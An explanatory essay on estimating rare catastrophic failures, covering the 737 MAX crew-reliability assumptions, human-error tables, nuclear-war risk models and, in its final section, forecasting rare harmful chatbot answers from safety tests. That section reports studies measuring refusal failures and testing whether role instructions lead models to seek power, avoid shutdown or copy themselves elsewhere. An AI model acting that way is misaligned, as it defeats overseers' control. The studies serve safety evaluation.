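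The House committee concluded that the FAA had grossly overestimated how many crews would respond correctly. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and that Republican members called it partisan. The FAA told the committee that it did not base its decisions only on TARAM, and that it had issued the directive and decided to require a design change before the analysis was complete. That is a fair answer to the charge that the FAA did nothing, but it doesn't explain why the agency trusted crews to cope until the new design was ready.

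Congress then commissioned an independent review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that TARAM had no mechanism for properly assessing how reliable crews are in the circumstances they face. Where data were missing, analysts mainly used engineering judgement to estimate the chance that a fault would lead to an accident. The review also found that when analysts considered uncertainty, they sometimes varied one assumption at a time, which hides the effect of several being wrong together. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

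The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight-control system before it allowed the MAX to fly passengers again, and it required simulator training for pilots. With these changes, safety depends much less on pilots following procedures and more on enforced barriers, so one bad sensor no longer creates an emergency that the crew must resolve within seconds.

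### Tables of human error

The National Academies contrasted the FAA's method with *human reliability analysis*, which nuclear engineers and NASA use to estimate how often people will fail at a task. Analysts break the task into small steps and identify how each could go wrong. They give each step a basic error probability, often from simulator data, and adjust it for factors such as training, fatigue and stress. They combine these probabilities to estimate how likely the whole task is to fail.

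One of the most widely used versions is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which includes dozens of pages of tables. Some typical entries are:

| Error | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Skipping a step in a short checklist while ticking off each step | 1 in 1,000 |
| Skipping a step in a long checklist without ticking them off | 1 in 100 |
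| Missing a colleague's mistake when checking routine work against written instructions | 1 in 10 |
| Failing to act on an alarm that sounds alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failing to act on one of ten alarms that sound together | 1 in 20 |
| Failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| An experienced operator mishandling a fast-changing emergency under threat to life | 1 in 4 |

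Swain and Guttmann gave each figure a wide range, often a factor of three to ten in either direction. Many of the figures rest on expert judgement, and they describe control rooms, where operators usually have minutes rather than seconds to respond. Pilots also train for sudden emergencies more than most operators do. Even so, the last entry suggests that 1 in 100 may have been optimistic. If a quarter of MAX crews had failed, the FAA's calculation would have given 385 crashes.

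### When one error makes the next more likely

A plant or cockpit often has a second person who can catch the first one's mistake. Multiplying their error probabilities is as unsafe as it is for two programs, because both people may see the same misleading display or share the same training. THERP corrects for this with five levels of dependence. If the second person would normally fail with probability k, the chance that they fail after the first has failed is

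P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

where a is the degree of dependence. It is 0 if the first error has no effect on the second and 1 if it always leads to another. The handbook's formulas all follow from five values of a:

| Dependence | a | Chance of a second error | If k is 1% | Chance of both errors, if each is 1% alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
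| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The chance of a second error cannot fall below a, however careful the checker is. A checker can therefore reduce the risk by at most a factor of 20 with low dependence and a factor of two with high dependence.

Suppose each pilot on a MAX flight would miss the fault 1 time in 10. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 1 time in 100, which matches the FAA's figure. With moderate dependence, the chance that both miss it is 2.3%, and the expected number of crashes rises from 15 to 35. With high dependence, the chance is 5.5% and the expected number is 85. High dependence seems closer to the truth, since both pilots heard the same alarms at the same time and neither knew about MCAS.

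Little evidence supports the values of a. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park tried to measure a by having students start up a simulated nuclear reactor and counting how often a student who had failed at one action also failed at a later one.

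In eight example pairs of actions, Yang and Park's estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100%, well above the handbook's low level. They call the results preliminary. The experiment was small, with only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures for each pair. Because every example had at least one double failure, the examples leave out any pairs for which the estimate would have been zero. Yang and Park also had to use students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on the simplified simulator, which leaves little data on the people whose reliability matters most.

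Dependence can also reduce risk. Herberger and Boring point out that an error can make a later success more likely, for example by alerting the crew that something is wrong. In a newer NRC method, analysts assess how the first failure changes the situation people face next, instead of choosing among five fixed levels of dependence. For the MAX, such an analysis might include the speed an aircraft gains during a few seconds of diving, which makes the next step of the procedure physically harder.

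### Limits on claims for human action

A long enough chain of human checks can give an extremely small probability on paper. Many nuclear assessors therefore set a floor, a minimum failure probability that they use whenever the calculation produces a smaller one. In Britain, the guidance for a method called NARA calls these floors *human performance limiting values*, and gives different ones for different conditions. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a study for the electricity industry, confirms the practice and compares it with others:

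| Source of the floor | Lowest failure probability accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Many early American plant studies, for one human action | 1 in 10,000 |
| MERMOS, a method that adds an allowance for unforeseen causes | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC guidance, for all the human failures in one accident sequence together | about 1 in 100,000 |

The main reason for a floor is to cover causes that analysts don't think of. The NRC gives the example of an operator having a heart attack, which few models of human error include. EPRI acknowledges that none of these numbers rests on objective evidence and that all reflect the judgement of whoever proposed them.

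Even the lower figures are meant for good conditions. The NRC considers a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 reasonable if the procedures and training fit the situation, the signs are clear, there is plenty of time, and the action is simple and familiar. The first MAX crews had none of these advantages, except perhaps that the final action was simple.

A floor on the failure probability of each human action also puts a floor on the total risk that anyone can claim. The MAX fleet would have had about 1,540 faults over its life. If crews had failed only once in 10,000 faults, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.15, and the total risk about 14%. Keeping the total risk below 1% would have required crews to fail less than once in 150,000 faults, a lower rate than any of these floors allows. To meet a 1% standard over 30 years, the designers had to make the faults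 much rarer or harmless, because no amount of crew training would have been enough.

### Faults nobody foresaw

Floors can also be too pessimistic. EPRI describes a type of reactor accident in which operators have tens of hours to turn on a cooling system. They have trained for it, several systems can do the job, and colleagues have time to correct any mistake. Analysts typically put the probability that the operators will fail at about 1 in 100,000, but the equipment is so reliable that this human failure still accounts for a significant part of the calculated meltdown risk. EPRI argues that this probability may be too high and can draw attention away from more serious dangers.

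The stronger case for keeping people involved is that they sometimes deal with faults no designer anticipated. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had never heard of MCAS, so they could not have been following a procedure written for it. They recognised that the stabiliser was misbehaving and found a way to stop it. A second copy of the same software would not have switched the first one off, as the crew did.

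Sometimes the right response departs from the rules. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after take-off from New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit before reaching that step on the checklist, which kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight-control protections working. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Officers who did not follow procedure may also have helped end a nuclear alert safely.

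Sullenberger later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that pilots should first face a crisis like the MAX's in a simulator, not with passengers on board. Simulators can also be used to measure how crews respond to a known fault. If 300 crews are tested and all succeed, the rule of three puts their failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Such a test would have been a far better basis for the FAA's assumption than judgement, provided the crews did not know the fault was coming.

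Nobody can test how a crew would handle an unknown fault. Investigators study crashes in detail, but a crew that fixes a problem may leave only a maintenance note, so accident statistics probably understate how often people prevent disasters. An assessor still can't subtract these recoveries from the total risk in advance, because no one knows which faults will occur or what share of them a crew could overcome.

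## Nuclear deterrence and the yearly chance of war

Nuclear deterrence is the policy of preventing a nuclear attack by threatening to answer it with another. It must work every year for as long as countries keep the weapons, because one failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. The safeguards are mostly people: officers who judge whether an alarm is real, crews who don't fire without orders, and leaders who decide whether to launch. No country has ever used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that could reply in kind, so analysts can't measure how often deterrence fails. Instead, they count the crises and false alarms that might have led to war and estimate how likely each was to escalate. Their estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war range from well under 0.1 per cent to several per cent.

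### Counting the steps towards a war

After 66 years without a nuclear war between nuclear-armed opponents, the rule of three gives a loose 95% upper bound of about 4.5% on the yearly chance of one. Showing at the same confidence level that the total risk over the next 50 years is below 1% would take 15,000 years without such a war.

*Precursor analysis* gets more out of the record by studying events that went part of the way to disaster. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains it with the Concorde crash of July 2000. A tyre burst on debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could have measured the first two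 steps on Concorde itself and estimated the other two from fires on other aircraft. The rate of the disaster is then

disaster rate = rate of the first step × chance of the second, given the first × chance of the third, given the second, and so on

With war, analysts have data for the early steps but nothing like the other airliners for the last ones.

### From a crisis over Cuba to full-scale war

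In 2008 Hellman published a preliminary estimate based on a single route to war, a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962. He sets out the steps in a course handout, Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*:

| Step | Basis | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three events in 50 years | 6% a year |
| A major crisis follows | One of those three | 1 in 3 |
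| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | Recollections of people involved in 1962 | 10% to 50% |
| Full-scale war follows | Judgement | 10% to 50% |
| All four steps | The product | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

The three events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to restore the naval blockade of Cuba, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis. Because there were only three events, the standard 95% interval for the yearly rate of such events is wide, from about 1% to 18%.

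President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, disagreed about the third step. Kennedy put the odds of war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while Bundy put them at about 1 in 100. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. That is a good reason to think Bundy's estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right minimum.

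Hellman called the result a lower bound because it left out every other route to war. He later dropped the chain and argued by elimination. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of 60 years without a war would be less than 1 in 500, so 10% is too high. At 0.1% a year, the world would be expected to last about 1,000 years and survive some 15 crises like the one in 1962, which he finds implausible. That leaves about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a per cent to 3%.

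The lower limit still depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If each had a 10% chance of war, the world would get through 15 of them without war about 20% of the time, compared with 86% at Bundy's 1%. In an essay on the crisis, Hellman (2022) puts the chance of escalation above 10%. One crisis in 66 years with a 10% chance of war gives a risk of only 0.15% a year. For crises this rare to account for a risk of 1% a year, two in three would have to end in war. Most of his later estimate must therefore come from other routes to war.

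### Minutes to judge a false alarm

One of those routes is *inadvertent war*, in which a country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a reply. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated its probability with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a disaster. They modeled how alarms move through the American warning system and assumed that the Russian system works in much the same way.

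| Stage | What brings it about | Known frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile Display Conference | One type of sensor indicates an attack | 43 to 255 a year in the United States, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type of sensor agrees | None or two a year in the same period |
| Missile Attack Conference | Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president | None known in the United States, one equivalent in Russia |

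In the 1995 Russian case, a Norwegian scientific rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders considered whether to respond.

Operators can identify most alarms as false if they have enough time to check. Leaders might have half an hour to decide how to respond if missiles seem to come from another continent, but almost no time if they seem to come from a submarine near the coast. Barrett and his co-authors assume that the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed to explain one. If y were two minutes, 14% of alarms would still be unexplained after four minutes and 0.7% after ten.

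In calm periods, an unexplained signal from one type of sensor should not be escalated. The analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, reported that American warning officers gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, the intelligence is already alarming, so a single faulty sensor can be enough. The crisis is a shared cause that weakens the protection against every false alarm while it lasts. It may also produce more alarms, because armies hold more exercises when tensions are high, but the fault tree treats the timing of alarms as random.

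The model is weakest at stages where no events have been observed. Over seven years there were 999 first-stage alarms, and none led to a launch. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. At about 143 alarms a year, that allows up to 0.43 launches a year, the same bound as seven years without a launch would give if the alarms were ignored. Precursors add information only if some of them reach a later stage, or if there is separate evidence about what happens there.

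Barrett and his co-authors start from a uniform prior on the probability of any step that has never occurred, as Littlewood and Strigini did for software. After n cases without the step, its average probability is 1/(n + 2). The 1995 alarm is the only one they know of that made a leader consider launching. With that single case and no launch, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of a launch the next time a leader considers it, though nearly all of that figure comes from the prior.

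Under the same formula, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk. Suppose a country has had serious alarms at a rate of *a* per year for 37 years and none has reached its leaders. The estimated chance that the next one will is 1/(37*a* + 2), so the yearly rate is *a*/(37*a* + 2). Two alarms a year give 2.6%, and one every five years gives 2.1%. Fewer alarms mean fewer chances for one to reach the leaders but also less evidence that officers stop them, and the two effects nearly cancel.

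The full model gives a median yearly chance of war of 0.9% and a mean of 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. About half the risk comes from calm periods. If the model assumes that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm periods, the median falls to 0.3% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the ranges more weight than any single value. At a yearly chance of 7%, the top of the main range, the chance of getting through the 37 years without a war would have been about 1 in 15.

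### Fourteen routes and no estimate

Two of the three later extended the approach to nuclear war between any countries. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios. In six, a country knowingly strikes first during a war or crisis. In four, a country mistakes an accidental, unauthorised or terrorist explosion for an attack by another country. The last four begin with false alarms caused by exercises, harmless events such as rocket launches, human mistakes or technical faults.

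Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents but declined to turn them into a probability, because that would require considerable guesswork about how close each one came to war. Some historians think many came close, and others think none has come close since 1945. Baum and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the lack of a third world war, because nobody would be alive to record one that had killed everybody. This objection applies only to the largest wars, since a smaller one would have left survivors to record it.

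Analysts' estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ widely, according to Scouras in *Framing the Questions*. When the American senator Richard Lugar asked security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The most common answer was about 5%, and most respondents expected terrorists to be responsible. The forecaster Nate Silver has assumed a chance of about 0.35% a year for large-scale nuclear war, which comes to 16% over 50 years.

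The published ranges give the following totals, if each rate stays constant for 50 years:

| Estimate | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman in 2008, Cuban crises only | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Hellman's later estimate, all routes | 15% | 39% | 78% |
| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms at any time | 1% | 36% | 97% |
| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms in crises only | 0.05% | 14% | 92% |

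The middle value in the first row assumes 0.1% a year, the geometric mean of Hellman's two limits. Three of the rows leave out whole classes of war, so the rows do not all estimate the same quantity. None of the high values would reassure someone who wanted an upper limit on the risk.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk in the main version would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, and the 50-year total from 36% to 14%. If both secretly took their forces off alert half the time, the median would fall to 0.5% and the total to 22%. The first measure gives people more time to judge an alarm. The second is closer to an enforced barrier, because a crew cannot quickly launch a missile that is not ready, whatever the crew believes.

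### When the safe choice departs from the plan

In November 1979 a technician at the American warning centre set off a false warning by loading a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack into an operational computer. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and bomber crews prepared for take-off. Both times the alarm went no further because officers followed procedure, checked the warning against the radars and satellites, and found no attack.

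The Soviet alarm of September 1983 depended more on one man. A satellite reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. Petrov later said he reported it as a false alarm, though popular accounts such as Common Dreams (2016), which misdates the alarm to 1985, say he did not report it at all. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. It is unclear how close this came to war. Barrett and colleagues place it at the second of their three stages, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But he had only minutes to judge an unfamiliar emergency, and the nuclear industry's tables list failure rates as high as one in four for experienced operators at this sort of task.

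Departures from orders can also make war more likely. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without authorisation. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that the United States would attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. Kennedy held back, which infuriated his military commanders. Following the plan would have brought war even closer.

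On the same day, American destroyers were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered his men to arm the torpedo before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Baum and his co-authors note that other accounts deny the submarine was ever close to firing. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* lists missteps, incomplete information and improper actions by subordinates among the ways the crisis could have escalated.

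Stricter obedience may not help. Suppose that once in 50 years a false alarm would lead to war if everyone followed the plan, and once in 50 years only obedience to orders prevents an unauthorised launch. If people comply with probability c on both occasions, the expected number of wars is c + (1 − c), which is 1 for any c. To reduce it, people would have to refuse in the first case and obey in the second, but during an alarm they may not know which they are facing. Petrov had only minutes to decide, much less time than Kennedy had.

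### Whether the rate has to fall

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) frames the policy question with the views of two former American defence secretaries. James Schlesinger expected the United States to need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara believed that combining nuclear weapons with human fallibility indefinitely "will destroy nations". At a constant 1% a year, a child who lives to 85 has a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war, and over unlimited time any constant rate above zero makes war practically certain. Hellman suggests that the highest acceptable yearly probability might therefore have to fall over time.

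The chances of escalation are guesses, and in Hellman's 2008 estimate the two guessed steps alone make the high result 25 times the low one. Hellman answers this objection by arguing that even a crude estimate can guide policy if the result is far from acceptable. If Bundy's 1% applies both to the first use of a nuclear weapon and to its escalation into full-scale war, and the yearly chance of a crisis is 2%, the risk is 2 in a million a year. That is still twice the rate of catastrophic failure that Hellman gives for a modern nuclear power plant, though that rate is a design goal that reactors may not meet. But the 50-year total would be only 0.01%, so whether the danger is large or remote depends on the guesses.

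A second objection is that the yearly risk may not stay constant. Scouras, in *Reflections*, argues that predictions of inevitable war need reconsidering because the risk will probably decline at some point. Hellman agrees that the risk has varied, and thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. This is a fair way to average over the next few decades, but it does not establish what happens over unlimited time, because the underlying rate could fall even if crises remain unpredictable.

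A steady decline in the yearly risk of war meets the finite-sum condition. If the risk starts at p and falls by a fraction g each year, the yearly risks add up to p/g. Starting from 1%, a decline of 2% a year gives a sum of 0.5, which limits the total chance of war to 39%. Keeping that chance below 10% would take a decline of about 9.5% a year, which halves the risk every seven years. If the risk starts at 0.1%, halving it about every 73 years is enough. A slow decline also does little for people alive now. Compared with a constant yearly risk of 1%, a 2% annual decline reduces the chance of war over 50 years only from 39% to 27%.

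Critics who say that states learn from crises can meet the condition in another way. Suppose each major crisis halves the chance that the next one ends in war. If the first has a 10% chance of ending in war, the total chance of war over all future crises never exceeds 19%. If the first has a 50% chance, the limit is 71%. But the lessons must keep accumulating. If leaders forget them after a generation, or if the risk never falls below a fixed minimum, the sum of the chances is infinite again. Complete disarmament would stop the sum from growing, provided that nobody rebuilt the weapons.

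The evidence that leaders have learned from past crises is mixed. There has been no repeat of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which supports the critics. Hellman replies that Reagan's blockade threat and the missile-defence dispute would not have arisen if leaders had learned the right lesson. Some experts also believe the risk rose again during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015. In his 2008 estimate, Hellman assumed that learning and failure to learn cancel out, which is no better supported than assuming steady progress.

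Another decade without war would not settle whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.5%, because such a decade is likely at either rate. Counts of false alarms and of how far each one went would show changes in the risk much earlier. The American warning command has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so in 2013 Barrett and his colleagues had to estimate the risk from alarms about 30 years old.

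## Forecasting chatbot answers too rare to appear in testing

A developer can ask a chatbot the same question 10,000 times and count the bad answers, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see how often it ends in war. But a safety test typically contains only hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send language models billions a day. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may therefore answer some after release. Refusal is a compliance safeguard because only the model's training keeps it from giving information it may well have.

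If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. At 10,000 such requests a day, that still allows up to 30 harmful answers. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a test with no failures. Their forecasts have worked, with large errors, for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. But the researchers assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, and a user who keeps trying breaks that assumption.

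### The probability behind a refusal

A chatbot writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random according to probabilities the model calculates. The same question can therefore get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*.

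If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one answer, then

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the total-risk formula with a different p for each use, and a few large values can account for most of the result. Suppose that out of 100,000 queries, one has an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest each have a probability of one in a billion. Almost all of the risk comes from that one query, and a test of 1,000 randomly chosen queries would miss it 99% of the time.

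Elicitation probabilities are more informative than a count of failures because they differ even among queries the model has always refused. If the riskiest queries in a test of 1,000 are much riskier than the rest, a test of 100,000 would probably contain even riskier ones.

### Extending a line beyond the data

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The riskiest of n queries can be expected to have an elicitation probability of roughly Q(n). A developer who has tested 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) directly, but needs Q(1,000,000) to prepare for a million queries.

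Jones and colleagues get there with *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution the samples come from. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. For high enough scores, a Gumbel tail gives a straight line:

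ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative

Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

A graph of −ln Q(n) against n is therefore a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they want to forecast.

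In practice, if an elicitation probability is written as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that Q(100) is 10^-8 and Q(1,000) is 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and if the pattern holds it will keep doing so:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
| --- | --- | --- |
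| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −1.1 | 1 in 12 |

In this example, the ten riskiest of 100,000 queries would carry about two thirds of the total risk.

The choice of a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy with training. A language model's average error on new text falls along a similar line as developers train it with more computing power, and searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. If the true tail is thicker, the forecast will be too low.

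### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for much larger sets. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and their base models. In most experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling any answers.

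They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the tested queries, not just the riskiest. The table converts each method's average error on a logarithmic scale into a factor, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the ten riskiest | Typical error, bell curve through all |
| --- | --- | --- |
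| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

The bell curve does badly because typical queries are a poor guide to extreme ones. The straight line does better, but an error of a factor of 19 in the chance of a harmful answer is still large for a safety case. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of tests, 72% were, and the average error implies that the rest missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. The line underestimated the riskiest query's probability about a third of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

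A fixed sentence is also a poor proxy for harm because the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. They forecast whether the riskiest query would produce such answers more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

Another experiment varied the standing instructions that developers usually give a chatbot to set its role, such as health adviser or sales assistant. It included no dangerous requests. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any led the model to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For the riskiest set, the forecast probability of the bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no instructions in the test had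 made the bad choice the likelier one, the error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the bell curve. These are the cases where a developer needs a forecast, and the method's advantage over the bell curve there is small. A model's choice on a written question may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

These forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to 90,000. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion needs a forecast that covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would take millions or billions of queries. The slope also depends on only ten points. If the exponent in the example shrank to 80% of its size at each step instead of 75%, the riskiest of a billion queries would have a probability of 1 in 37 rather than 1 in 12. The forecasts have no error bars, so they are best guesses at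 the risk rather than upper limits on it.

### Measuring one query cheaply

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the weakness of using a fixed sentence. They began by measuring how much they would miss by checking only one answer. They gave 313 harmful requests from a standard test set to five small models with public weights, and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. They took one answer per request, built from the model's most likely token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

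| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models would look equally safe on the usual test, although they differ by ten percentage points over many samples. A request that got no harmful answer in 10,000 samples isn't proven safe, because its chance of getting one could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The leading commercial chatbots are far larger than these models and have other safeguards, so the percentages don't apply to them.

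Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

estimate = average of (probability of the answer under the original ÷ probability under the copy), counting harmless answers as zero

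Suppose the copy gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times more likely to come from the copy than from the original. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers.

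The estimates generally agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion, because 10,000 samples are far too few to measure an event that rare. The estimates also depend on the judge's accuracy. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers halves the estimate, and one that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 can hide any true rate below that. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

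### The same question in 25 wordings

Angell and colleagues then tested how much an elicitation probability depends on wording. They had a language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rephrasings had nearly the same meaning and were not attempts to get around the model's training, but the estimated probability still often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the riskiest rewording.

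A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about a topic. To forecast the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues used the whole spread of estimates. If F is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ = 1 − F^n

This is the total-risk formula with 1 − F in place of p. When F was estimated from a random 30% of the 7,725 queries, the formula closely predicted the results for the other 70%.

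This test was easy in two ways. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so the forecast went only slightly beyond the data. The 25 wordings of each request were also divided at random, so almost every request would have had some wordings in each group. The result shows that the method can make predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar topics. The method could supply better measurements for the straight-line forecast, as Angell and colleagues suggest, but nobody has yet shown how accurate the combination would be.

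### Probabilities too small to sample

Sometimes a failure is rare because few inputs trigger it, not because the model seldom answers a particular input badly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the general problem as *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given an exact description of how inputs are generated, when that probability is too small to estimate by sampling. Their models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs, as it did for Butler and Finelli's flight software.

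Wu and Hilton studied three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then gave each estimation method compute equal to 65,536 runs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would have a 0.007% chance of appearing.

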